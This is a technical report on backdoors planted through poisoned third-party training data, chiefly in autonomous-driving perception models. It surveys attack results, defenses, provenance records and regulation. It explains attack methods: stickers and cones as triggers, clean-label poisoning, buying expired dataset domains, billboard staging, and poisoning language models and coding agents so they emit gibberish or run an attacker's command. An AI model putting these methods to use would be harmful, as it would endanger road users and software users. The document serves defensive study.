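# Backdoors from third-party training data in safety-critical systems: defending during training or after it

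## What a backdoor is and how training data can plant one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule, learned during training, that produces behavior an attacker chose when a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a sticker, a phrase, a traffic cone or another car's maneuver. Without it, the model behaves as its developers expect, so it passes ordinary tests.

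The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with training data. Developers rarely produce all of their data themselves. They also use third-party data, which includes data they buy, share, download or pay crowd workers to label. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in their survey, *Backdoor Learning*, that using outside datasets saves money but reduces developers' control over training. A company that trains a driving model on images it did not collect can try to keep a backdoor out during training, or it can look for one in the finished model.

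### Why a model learns a planted rule

An image classifier is a function that turns an image into a score for each class, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train it, a program takes images that people have labeled, measures how far the scores for each image are from its label (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The program goes through the whole collection many times.

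Nobody tells the program which features to use. Red octagons usually carry the label "stop sign", so weights that respond to red octagons lower the loss. The same holds for any other pattern that predicts a label, sensible or not. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that ordinary datasets are full of such patterns. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, adding antlers to a picture of something else makes a classifier more likely to answer "deer", though no attacker planted that association. The researchers then planted a similar one by pasting hats onto cat photographs in a training set, and the resulting model was more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. They conclude that a trigger is one more feature in the data, and that nobody can tell it from the natural ones without assuming something about the data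 or the attack.

A training example that someone has altered or staged to teach a backdoor is a poisoned sample. The poisoning rate, written ρ below, is the share of poisoned samples in the training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split the training loss into a clean part and a poisoned part. In averages rather than sums, it reads:

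**total loss = (1 − ρ) × average loss on clean samples + ρ × average loss on poisoned samples**

The developer runs exactly the same minimization as always. The poisoned part comes along with the data.

A model can usually learn the attacker's task without getting worse at the real one, because the two tasks concern different inputs. A network with enough capacity can learn to label a stop sign correctly when it has no sticker and as a speed limit sign when it has one. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this "learning two classifiers in one". They define memorization capacity as a measure of how much irrelevant material a type of model can memorize with arbitrary labels while staying correct on real data. The attack fails when a model lacks this capacity. For example, suppose a linear classifier must keep every training point a fixed distance from its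 decision boundary, and the trigger moves an image by less than that distance. If the training set contains enough poisoned samples, no such classifier can fit all of the data. Large neural networks are seldom this constrained.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, for some simple families of models, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. Adding clean data therefore lowers the poisoning rate but does not prevent the backdoor.

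Khaddaj and colleagues measured how poisoned training images affect a model's behavior on images with and without the trigger. They put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabeled those images as the attacker's chosen class, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the resulting dataset. The more red-square images a model was trained on, the more strongly it assigned other red-square images to the attacker's class, while its outputs on clean images stayed about the same.

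Recent theory helps explain why poisoning changes accuracy on clean inputs so little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a very small model exactly. The model is a single artificial neuron with one quadratic feature, trained to separate two clouds of points. Without poison, the weight on the quadratic feature is zero. Poisoned samples make the weight nonzero, and the feature then detects the trigger. To first order, the poison shifts the two clean classes by opposite amounts, and the effects on accuracy cancel. The remaining change in clean accuracy grows with the square of the poisoning rate, so a tenfold cut in poison shrinks it about a hundredfold.

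In the same model, an attacker who poisons fewer samples to avoid detection needs a stronger trigger. With 100 times fewer poisoned samples, the trigger must be ten times stronger to have the same effect on a purely linear classifier, but only about three times stronger for a neuron that can adapt its feature to the data. This is a toy model, and the main tests of its formulas used points drawn from bell curves fitted to image datasets instead of the images themselves. However, a full network also required a weaker trigger when it could learn its own features.

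However, making the trigger too strong during training can weaken the attack. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. They varied the trigger's strength in training and held it fixed at test time. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack's success rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. They argue that a very strong trigger makes the poisoned samples so easy to classify that the samples stop influencing the weights. This is awkward for defenders, because an attack with a stronger trigger may reduce clean accuracy even less.

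### The stop-sign experiment

Research on backdoors in deep networks began in 2017, and its best-known early experiment used road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took a standard sign detector and a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs, grouped into stop, speed limit and warning signs. They added copies of the stop sign images with a small picture near the bottom of the sign, about the size of a Post-it note, and labeled these copies "speed limit". They tried three pictures.

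| Trigger in the training data | Average clean accuracy | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The last column shows the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. With the yellow square, clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points and the ASR was 90.3%. With the flower, clean accuracy was slightly higher than the honest model's.

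The averages don't show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class the attack targeted, dropped by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb. A developer who compared the models class by class might have become suspicious, but a developer who has only the poisoned dataset has no cleanly trained model to compare against.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Because they tested only one sign, this shows that the attack can work on a real sign but not how reliably. Another version of the attack made the model assign any sign with the trigger to a random wrong class, and accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3%. In a late layer of this model, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, which is one reason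 to hope that inspecting a finished model can reveal a backdoor.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has subtly altered to fool a model. In the longer 2019 version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attacker interferes with training. An adversarial example exploits flaws in an honestly trained model, so the attacker has to find a pattern that happens to work, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and gets the model to learn it during training.

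### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer downloads 50,000 labeled images in ten equal classes. An attacker has put a small sticker on 500 of them and changed their labels to "speed limit", so the poisoning rate is 1%.

Early in training, the model has learned the ordinary features but does not yet use the sticker. Its predictions therefore disagree with the labels on nearly all of the 500 poisoned samples, which accounts for about one percentage point of training error. The easiest way to remove that error is to learn a single rule, that a sticker means "speed limit". The rule adds almost no error on the other 49,500 images, because none of them has a sticker.

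The developer tests the model on 10,000 clean images, and it gets 9,380 right. A model without the backdoor would have got 9,400 right, but chance alone moves such a count by about 24 either way, so the gap of 20 isn't evidence of a backdoor. The attacker adds the sticker to the 9,000 test images that are not speed-limit signs, and the model classifies 8,950 of them as speed-limit signs, an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.4%.

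A poisoning rate of 1% is normal in research. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests 12 attacks against 16 defenses, uses five rates from 0.1% to 10%. Results vary between experiments. In one by Khaddaj and colleagues, with 1.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and mislabeled, the model classified 86.6% of clean images and 19.9% of triggered ones correctly. In another at the same rate, it still classified 49.6% of triggered images correctly, so the backdoor failed on about half of them. At a 5% rate, accuracy on triggered images fell to 12.9% in the first experiment and 10.7% in the second. Some attacks need far less poisoned data. Guo and colleagues describe one on face recognition, with black-framed glasses as the trigger, that exceeded 90% ASR with about one poisoned sample in 10,000.

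### Labels and triggers

The attacks described so far, apart from the hats, are dirty-label attacks, meaning that their poisoned samples have wrong labels. A person who checked a stop sign labeled "speed limit" would probably catch the mistake. The attacker is protected by how few samples are poisoned. Someone who inspects 200 random images from the worked example will see about two poisoned ones.

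In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample has the correct label. The attacker alters images that already belong to the target class, for instance by adding a faint pattern to images of real speed-limit signs, and the people who label them do so honestly. The hats on cats worked this way. Because the labels are all correct, checking them does not reveal the attack.

Clean-label attacks used to need more poisoned data. A model can recognize a speed-limit sign without the pattern, so it is less likely to learn the pattern. In the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, accuracy on triggered images was 75.6% with 1.5% clean-label poison and 41.9% with 5%, a much weaker effect than dirty-label poison had. The gap has since narrowed a lot. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label attack that reached up to 95.7% ASR on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned samples, or 0.04% of the training set.

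A trigger can be fixed or input-dependent. A fixed trigger, like the yellow square, is the same in every input. An input-dependent trigger changes with the image, so a pattern that works on one photograph doesn't work on the next. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, report that many classical defenses do well against reusable patches but struggle with input-dependent triggers. Methods that search for one universal pattern can't find one when the trigger changes with each image.

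### What the attacker controls

How much the attacker controls matters more for the choice of defense than the look of the trigger. Li and colleagues distinguish three situations.

- **The developer uses a third-party dataset.** The attacker controls training samples and nothing else. The developer controls the data, the training procedure, the finished model and how it runs.
- **The developer rents a third party's training platform.** The attacker can change the data and the training procedure. The developer gets a model back and can modify it.
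- **The developer adopts a third party's model.** The attacker has controlled everything up to delivery. The developer controls how the model runs, and can modify it only if the weights come with it.

With each step down this list, the attacker gains control and the defender loses it. Li and colleagues add that defenses built for the later situations also work in the earlier ones, but the reverse is not generally true. A developer with a suspect dataset can defend during training, after it, or both, while one who receives a finished model can only defend afterwards. So whether training-time defense beats later repair is a question only for the developer in the first situation, where the attacker controls only the data.

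This attacker is also weaker than one who controls training, because the poison has to work in a normal training run that the attacker can neither watch nor adjust. Someone who controls training can rewrite the loss, edit the weights by hand or try again. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tests attackers of this stronger kind on CIFAR-10, training 50 models per attack and keeping the best, which a person who only uploads poisoned images to a public collection can't do. The best model with a BadNets-style backdoor scored 81.2% on clean images, against 81.4% for a model without a backdoor, and 10.1% on triggered images, about the same as guessing. When an attacker edits the weights directly, the training data may hold no trace of the backdoor, in which case screening the data won't help.

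Many published results mix the two kinds of attacker. *BadNets*, for example, assumes a dishonest training contractor who can change anything. The backdoors were planted through poisoned data, which a data-only attacker could also have supplied, but in some of the handwritten-digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to change training settings before the attack worked. Results like these show a developer what poisoned data can do, but may overstate how reliably it works when the attacker doesn't control training.

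Many teams start from a downloaded network and retrain only part of it, so a backdoor can come from a third-party model as well as from third-party data. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign model, kept its early layers and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. The same procedure using a US model without a backdoor gave 72.7% and 70.2%. Cleaning the training data doesn't address the risk from the downloaded model.

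### Where a defender can act

A developer who controls the whole process has four points at which to act.

| Point | What the defender does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Finds and removes suspect samples | The dataset, and often a trial model trained on it |
| During training | Changes the procedure so that the backdoor does not stick | The dataset and control of training |
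| On the finished model | Looks for a backdoor, or alters the weights to remove it | The weights, or at least the ability to query the model; usually a trusted clean set |
| In use | Rejects or cleans inputs that seem to carry a trigger | Access to live inputs, and enough speed |

A trusted clean set is a small dataset that the defender knows to be free of poison. For a team that bought all its data, this may be the hardest item in the table to get. Speed matters most in autonomous driving, which Guo and colleagues give as their example of a system where a trigger detector must decide in time. A defense at any point may also face an adaptive attack, whose designer knows which defense is in use. Khaddaj and colleagues note that each defense rests on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it.

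Researchers group backdoor defenses by stage in different ways, and the labels can mislead. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, use three stages: before or during training, post-training, and "in-flight", meaning while the model is in use. Guo and colleagues also use three, called training-dataset level, model level and data level. Their "data level" means inspecting the inputs that reach a deployed model, not the training data. Other papers use "post-processing" for work on a finished model.

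In this report, *data screening* means finding and removing suspect samples before the final model trains on the data. *Robust training* means changing the training procedure so that a model trained on poisoned data does not keep the backdoor. Both are *training-time defenses*, which require access to the data and control of training. A *post-hoc defense* is anything applied to a finished model, whether it detects a backdoor, repairs the weights or filters inputs while the model is in use.

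Two common kinds of defense are borderline cases. Some methods train a throwaway model on the suspect data, use it to find the poisoned samples, and then train a new model from scratch on the rest. This counts as data screening because the deployed model never trains on the removed samples. Other methods briefly fine-tune the finished model on a trusted clean dataset. This counts as post-hoc defense, even though it involves training, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the defense begins.

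## Tracing where the data came from and who could have changed it

A team that trains a driving model on third-party data can begin by listing its sources. For each source, it records separately who could have changed the images, the labels, and the scene in front of the camera. Making the list takes little effort, and later defenses depend on it. A team can only screen data it holds, and it can only compare suppliers if it knows which samples each one provided.

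*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) sorts attacks on a car's vision system by whether they enter through the data, the model or the live input. The table below covers the data, and also downloaded networks (base models), because these carry the effects of data that somebody else chose.

| Source | Who can change the images | Who can change the labels | Who can change the recorded scene |
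|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from the company's own cars | Staff, or an intruder in the cars or storage | Whoever labels the logs later | Anyone on the road |
| Annotation vendor | The vendor, if it sends back image files as well as labels | The vendor, its workers and its subcontractors | Nobody new |
| Public dataset | The publisher, or whoever runs a copy of the download site | The same people | Anyone on those streets during recording |
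| Crowd-sourced street photos | Each person who uploads | Uploaders or volunteer labelers | Each person who uploads |
| Images scraped from the web | Whoever controls the web address on the day of the download | Often the same person, because the caption comes from the page | Whoever took the picture |
| Simulated driving | Whoever can edit the simulator or its 3D objects | Whoever can edit the labeling code | Whoever designs the scenarios |
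| Base model | Its publisher, and everyone who supplied the publisher's data | The same people | The same people |

Outsiders could influence a company's own logs, because the company doesn't control the streets its cars record. Simulated data is less exposed to outsiders, but a single altered 3D model of a road sign could appear in thousands of images, each with a correct label.

A team can usually trace a base model only as far as its publisher, and even a complete record of the publisher's data might not reveal a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could backdoor a finished model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The data record wouldn't show that edit, so the team would have to find the backdoor in the model itself.

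### Buying a piece of a web-scale dataset

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer has to download the pictures, sometimes from a list that is years old. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker can use that delay. Some of the domains on the lists had expired and were for sale. Anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address, and every developer who downloads the collection after that will receive the new picture with the original caption.

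The researchers calculated that buying about $60 worth of the expired domains would have given them control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of captioned images each. They also bought some of the domains, served no altered images, and found from the request logs that people were still downloading the collections.

In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Black-framed glasses worked as a trigger in face recognition at roughly the same poisoning rate, but the two cases are only loosely comparable. The glasses attack poisoned the data for the final task, whereas a driving team would mostly use scraped images for pretraining, the broad first stage of training, and then train further on road data.

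A second attack in the same paper targets sites that anyone can edit and that publish periodic snapshots, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who makes a malicious edit just before a snapshot can get it into the saved copy, even if moderators undo the edit within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have reached 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way. A site for crowd-sourced street photos would have the same weakness if it exported its data on a predictable schedule.

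### Why a small share can be enough

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that even 0.01% can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models proportionally more text but mixed in a fixed number of poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

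The backdoor was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Manoj and Blum's result for simple models, that clean data does not dilute the attack, also held in these large networks.

The number 250 shouldn't be applied to driving, because it comes from language models that were taught to produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behavior to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a harder one, training a command-line agent to run an attacker's command when it sees the trigger. They poisoned up to 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), and the backdoor survived clean later training. Their largest model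 produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. So the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the behavior and the trigger, and nobody has established a number for driving models.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular job. A team often gets that dataset from one or two suppliers, so each may provide a large share of it. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers warned about fine-tuning coding agents, which are language models that read files and run commands on a user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and models can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

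*Kerkoporta*, a research paper from the same month with three authors in common, has detailed measurements. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned ones. They tested the backdoor on tasks like those in training and on five code repositories that the models had not seen.

They report the amount of poison relative to the clean tasks, and they add a matching harmless example for each poisoned one. The table converts their figures to a share of all training samples.

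| Poison relative to clean tasks | Share of all training samples | Attack success on unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Up to about 8% | 0% (one type of attack tested) |
| 25% | About 17% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 25% | 84–95% |

On familiar tasks, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time at both higher rates. A test that resembles the poisoned data can therefore greatly overstate how well a backdoor will work elsewhere.

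These rates are far higher than 250 documents in a whole corpus. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* also has more control than a data supplier, because they run the training procedure as well as choosing the data, and they publish the finished model for others to download. The attack also needed poisoned examples in which the model acknowledges the trigger in its written reasoning. Without those passages, success on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. A customer who read the examples would have a good chance of noticing the passages, so supplying such data would be risky, whereas the user of a downloaded model never sees the examples.

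### Changing the street instead of the dataset

All of these attackers alter a file. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes one who never touches the dataset. The target is a traffic-light classifier that was trained in one town and is about to be retrained in another, where the lights look different. The attacker rents electronic billboards next to some of the lights. While the company's cars collect data, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. Honest people then label the lights correctly. After the retraining, the attacker swaps the pictures to make the classifier misread the lights.

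Patel and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a second town that had 37 traffic lights. Before retraining, the classifier got 65.5% of the second town's lights right. Retraining on clean data raised this to 98.25%, even with the billboards present in the test, so the billboards themselves did not impair the classifier. Retraining on poisoned data produced very different results.

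| Lights with a billboard during training | Accuracy with swapped pictures, billboards at the same lights | Accuracy with swapped pictures, billboards at different lights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.9% | – |

The last column matters most for a real fleet because it shows that the classifier applied the false rule at junctions where it had never seen a billboard. Moving the billboards by a few meters made little difference. Retraining only the final layers, about a fifth of the weights, helped somewhat. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy on those lights was 73.7%, compared with 62.4% when the team retrained all the weights.

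Still, the false rule only partly replaced the real one. The swap put a wrong picture beside every light, so a model that looked only at billboards would have scored zero. Even in the worst case, the classifier got a third of the lights right.

The attack has only run in simulation, on a small network with three possible outputs. The attacker also has to synchronize the billboards with the lights and keep them running throughout data collection. Three lights are 8% of the lights in that town but would be a tiny share of a national fleet's data, and Patel and colleagues did not test shares that small. Even so, the experiment shows a gap in any system of records, because the images are exactly what the cameras saw, the labels are right, and the company's own cars collected everything.

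### Records, audits and second labels

The basic control is a record for every sample that lists its source, its contributor, the time and place of collection, and a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. If the publishers of the web-scale collections had released a hash for each image, developers could have detected a picture that someone swapped after buying a domain. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing hashes, but a strict check also discards pictures that websites have resized or recompressed for innocent reasons.

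A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after someone computes the hash. If the file already contained poisoned data at that point, it will still pass the check.

Digital signatures add proof that the holder of a secret key approved the file. They fail when an attacker takes control of the approval process. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how, in June 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with valid supply-chain signatures. A signed training dataset would have the same problem.

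A company can audit the people who handle its data by asking the vendor who does the labeling, whether it uses subcontractors, who can edit finished work and whether it logs those edits. The company can also check a random sample itself, but this works poorly when few examples are poisoned. If one image in a thousand is poisoned, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including a poisoned image. For a 95% chance, the team would have to check about 3,000 images, and the person checking would still have to recognize the poisoned one.

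In duplicate labeling, two or more people label each image separately. Suppose one worker in 20 is malicious and the company assigns each image to two workers at random. If only one of them is malicious, a wrong label will conflict with the honest one, and the image will be reviewed. A wrong label goes undetected only when both are malicious, which happens for about one image in 400 if the workers are independent. If the vendor is the attacker, it controls both labels, so the second should come from a different company. Duplicate labeling does nothing against clean-label attacks or staged scenes.

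A team can also limit how much of the dataset comes from any one contributor. This helps against attacks that need a large share of the data, such as the one in *Kerkoporta*, but much less against attacks that need only a few samples. In a dataset of a million images, a 1% limit still allows each contributor 10,000 images, while the *Checkerboard* attack on CIFAR-10 used 20. An attacker can also open several accounts to get around the limit. For road data, the team could similarly limit how many images of one kind of sign or light show the same junction or billboard.

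These controls establish where a sample came from and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether it was harmless to begin with. To check that, a team has to examine the samples themselves, for example with statistical screening. If a backdoor turns up later, the team can use the records to find everything else from the same source and retrain without it.

### Training a separate model for each contributor

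One defense, described in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022), uses the records during training. It is based on the observation that an attacker who sneaks data into a shared collection is usually one of several contributors, but it doesn't try to identify which one.

1. The team keeps a tag on every sample that identifies its contributor. The tag can be anonymous.
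2. It trains one model on the first contributor's images and labels, together with everybody else's images but without their labels. The training program guesses the missing labels as it goes along, a technique called semi-supervised learning.
3. It repeats this for each contributor, so five contributors give five models.
4. In use, every model classifies each new image, and the system combines their answers. It can take a simple majority or give more weight to models that seem more reliable.

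A false label from one contributor reaches only that contributor's model. The other models also train on the image of the stickered stop sign, but without the false speed-limit label. When the sticker appears on the road, one model gives the attacker's answer and the others should outvote it.

Dawson and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. One to three of the five contributors were attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data, put a trigger on every image they supplied and gave those images the same false label. The traffic-sign results follow.

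| Training method | Attackers | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with each attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.5% | 0.5% |
| Contributor-aware | 1 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 93.9% | 0.7%, 3.5%, 5.2% |
| Contributor-aware | 3 | 97.5% | 96.9%, 97.0%, 97.0% |

These results are striking, especially with three attackers among five contributors. However, the contributor-aware models used a different network and training method from the ordinary model, so part of their gain on clean signs probably didn't come from the defense.

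The attackers were also easy to beat. Each had a different trigger and target class, so they never voted for the same false label. Three contributors who agreed on one trigger and one false label would have had a majority, but Dawson and colleagues did not test that case. Each attacker also gave every image the same label, so a model trained on those labels would probably give that label to any image. A patient attacker would label most images correctly and poison only a few, which would make that contributor's model look reliable.

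Clean-label poison may evade the method. If a faint pattern sits on real speed-limit signs, the other models will probably correctly label those images "speed limit" and then train on the pairing of pattern and label. The same applies to a billboard that all the contributors' cars drive past. The method also requires each contributor to supply enough labeled examples of every class, which a vendor hired only to label pedestrians won't do, and the car has to run several models at once.

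### What laws, standards and guidance ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, its voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning, in March 2025. The guide classifies backdoor and clean-label poisoning, reviews the defenses and their limits, and suggests that dataset publishers release hashes so that downloaders can check the data.

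Of these texts, *AI Data Security* is the closest to a working checklist for this problem. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued it in May 2025. It advises organizations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, verify hashes, sign approved changes and control access. It also warns that attackers can buy expired domains that a dataset links to, or edit web pages just before a snapshot of them is taken for a dataset.

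The EU AI Act is binding, but it applies to cars indirectly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply that article directly to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, under which a vehicle model must be approved before sale. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles.

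It is also unclear which parts of a car those rules would cover. Working from the 2021 proposal for the Act, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that the rules would concern "safety components". In machinery law, that term means parts the product can run without, but in a self-driving car almost everything that matters for safety is also necessary for driving. They ask for a clear definition of which AI systems count. The Commission proposed changes to the Act's timetable in November 2025, so a team should take its dates from the text in force.

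UN Regulation No. 155 applies more directly to carmakers. It requires them to run a cybersecurity management system and show how they handle risks from their suppliers. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. The supplier requirement can reasonably be read to include data vendors, but the regulation's original list of threats covers vehicle software, networks and stored data and does not mention poisoned training data.

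ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it manage datasets over their whole life, from requirements through collection to verification and maintenance. It mainly covers accidental errors and gaps in data, and carmakers mostly handle deliberate attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

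None of the five sets a maximum poisoning rate or prescribes a particular test for backdoors, so a company that follows all of them still has to decide how much checking is enough.

### The record of real incidents

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor from poisoned training data in a deployed vehicle. The driving cases in the literature are experiments.

Good figures are missing outside driving as well. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, reports that none of the analyst and survey sources it checked gives a rate of data poisoning. It also reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. That incident and the hijacked software packages show that attackers can get into the channels AI teams download from. In both cases, though, the harm came from ordinary malicious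 code, not from a model that had learned a hidden rule.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that driving models are clean. If a backdoored model misread a sign and caused a crash, the error would look much like a clean model's mistakes. An investigator would need the training data and its records to tell the difference, which is a good reason to keep both for as long as the model is in use.

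## What poisoned data can make a driving system do

Self-driving software usually works in stages. Perception finds lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Researchers have used poisoned data to plant backdoors in perception and prediction models, and in language models that answer questions about the road. Most of these experiments tested a single model on recorded data, without a car.

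### How driving differs from sorting images

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, and the answer is right or wrong. A lane detector returns a series of points along each lane boundary. An object detector returns any number of boxes, each with a position, a size and a class, and a prediction model returns a path. These outputs can be slightly or badly wrong, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack. Their criteria vary widely, which makes the success rates below hard to compare.

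The trigger also has to work when seen from a moving car. An object that covers a few pixels at 80 meters covers thousands at 5 meters, and its angle and lighting change as the car approaches. But the attacker can choose from many inconspicuous triggers, because objects such as traffic cones, patches of mud and window stickers are common on roads.

Most self-driving cars have several sensors. If a backdoor makes the camera model miss a pedestrian, a laser scanner may still detect them. How much protection this gives depends on how the software combines the sensors' data.

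### Lane detection

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents the first backdoor attack on lane detection. In its scenario, the attacker is a malicious annotation vendor that can alter a small share of the images and labels. The vendor has no influence on training and doesn't know what type of lane detector the customer will use.

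The trigger is two traffic cones close together in the adjacent lane, one upright and one on its side. The researchers looked through common road datasets and found no such arrangement, so ordinary roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor. They inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a highway dataset, and redrew a lane boundary in each so it bent the wrong way. They measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lanes.

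| Detector | Honest model, cones present | 20 poisoned images, cones present | 100 poisoned images, cones present | Backdoored models, no cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 0.8° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 0.6° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 0.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 2.7° |

Twenty images are about 0.6% of the training set, and using five times as many added little. The paper's introduction also gives a success rate of about 96%, but the angles are more informative because, as Han and colleagues point out, two attacks with the same success rate can push a car off course by very different amounts.

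In a second version, every poisoned image looks normal and has a correct label. Training programs shrink images to a fixed size before using them, which turns these files into a different picture, with the cones and a road that bends the other way. The average error was between 21 and 35 degrees. The mismatch is visible only after resizing, and a team that controls its own training can easily add a check of the resized images.

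Han and colleagues also tested the attack on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and an unmanned ground vehicle, in a parking area and on a road. With the cones in place, the unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, steered left and hit roadside trees. This is the best evidence so far that poisoned labels can lead to a collision. However, the researchers show the road tests in pictures and videos but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the vehicle would have crashed.

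A newer attack, presented at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, is harder to spot but requires the attacker to know more. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the original training data and knows which detector the victim will use. The attacker finds where on the road a change would affect that detector most, then uses an image generator to add a patch of mud or a cone there. The false labels shift all the lanes sideways by 60 pixels, rotate them by 9 degrees or remove them.

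For shifted and rotated lanes, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of the attacker's target, not the share of images. For removed lanes, it is the share of lanes that disappear. The table shows averages over the attack types tested, with mud as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned.

| Detector | ASR, city streets (CULane) | ASR, highways (TuSimple) | Clean accuracy on city streets, honest → backdoored |
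|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 76.4% | 90.8% | 75.0% → 74.2% |
| ADNet | 66.5% | 80.7% | 85.5% → 82.4% |
| SCNN | 70.7% | 93.5% | 69.8% → 68.8% |
| RESA | 73.4% | 95.4% | 79.0% → 77.4% |

City streets are harder to attack than highways. The earlier lane attack also did worse on city streets when Liao and colleagues reran it in their own setup, reaching 64% with LaneATT, compared with 89% on highways. Results from TuSimple alone, including the angles above, may therefore overstate the danger in a city.

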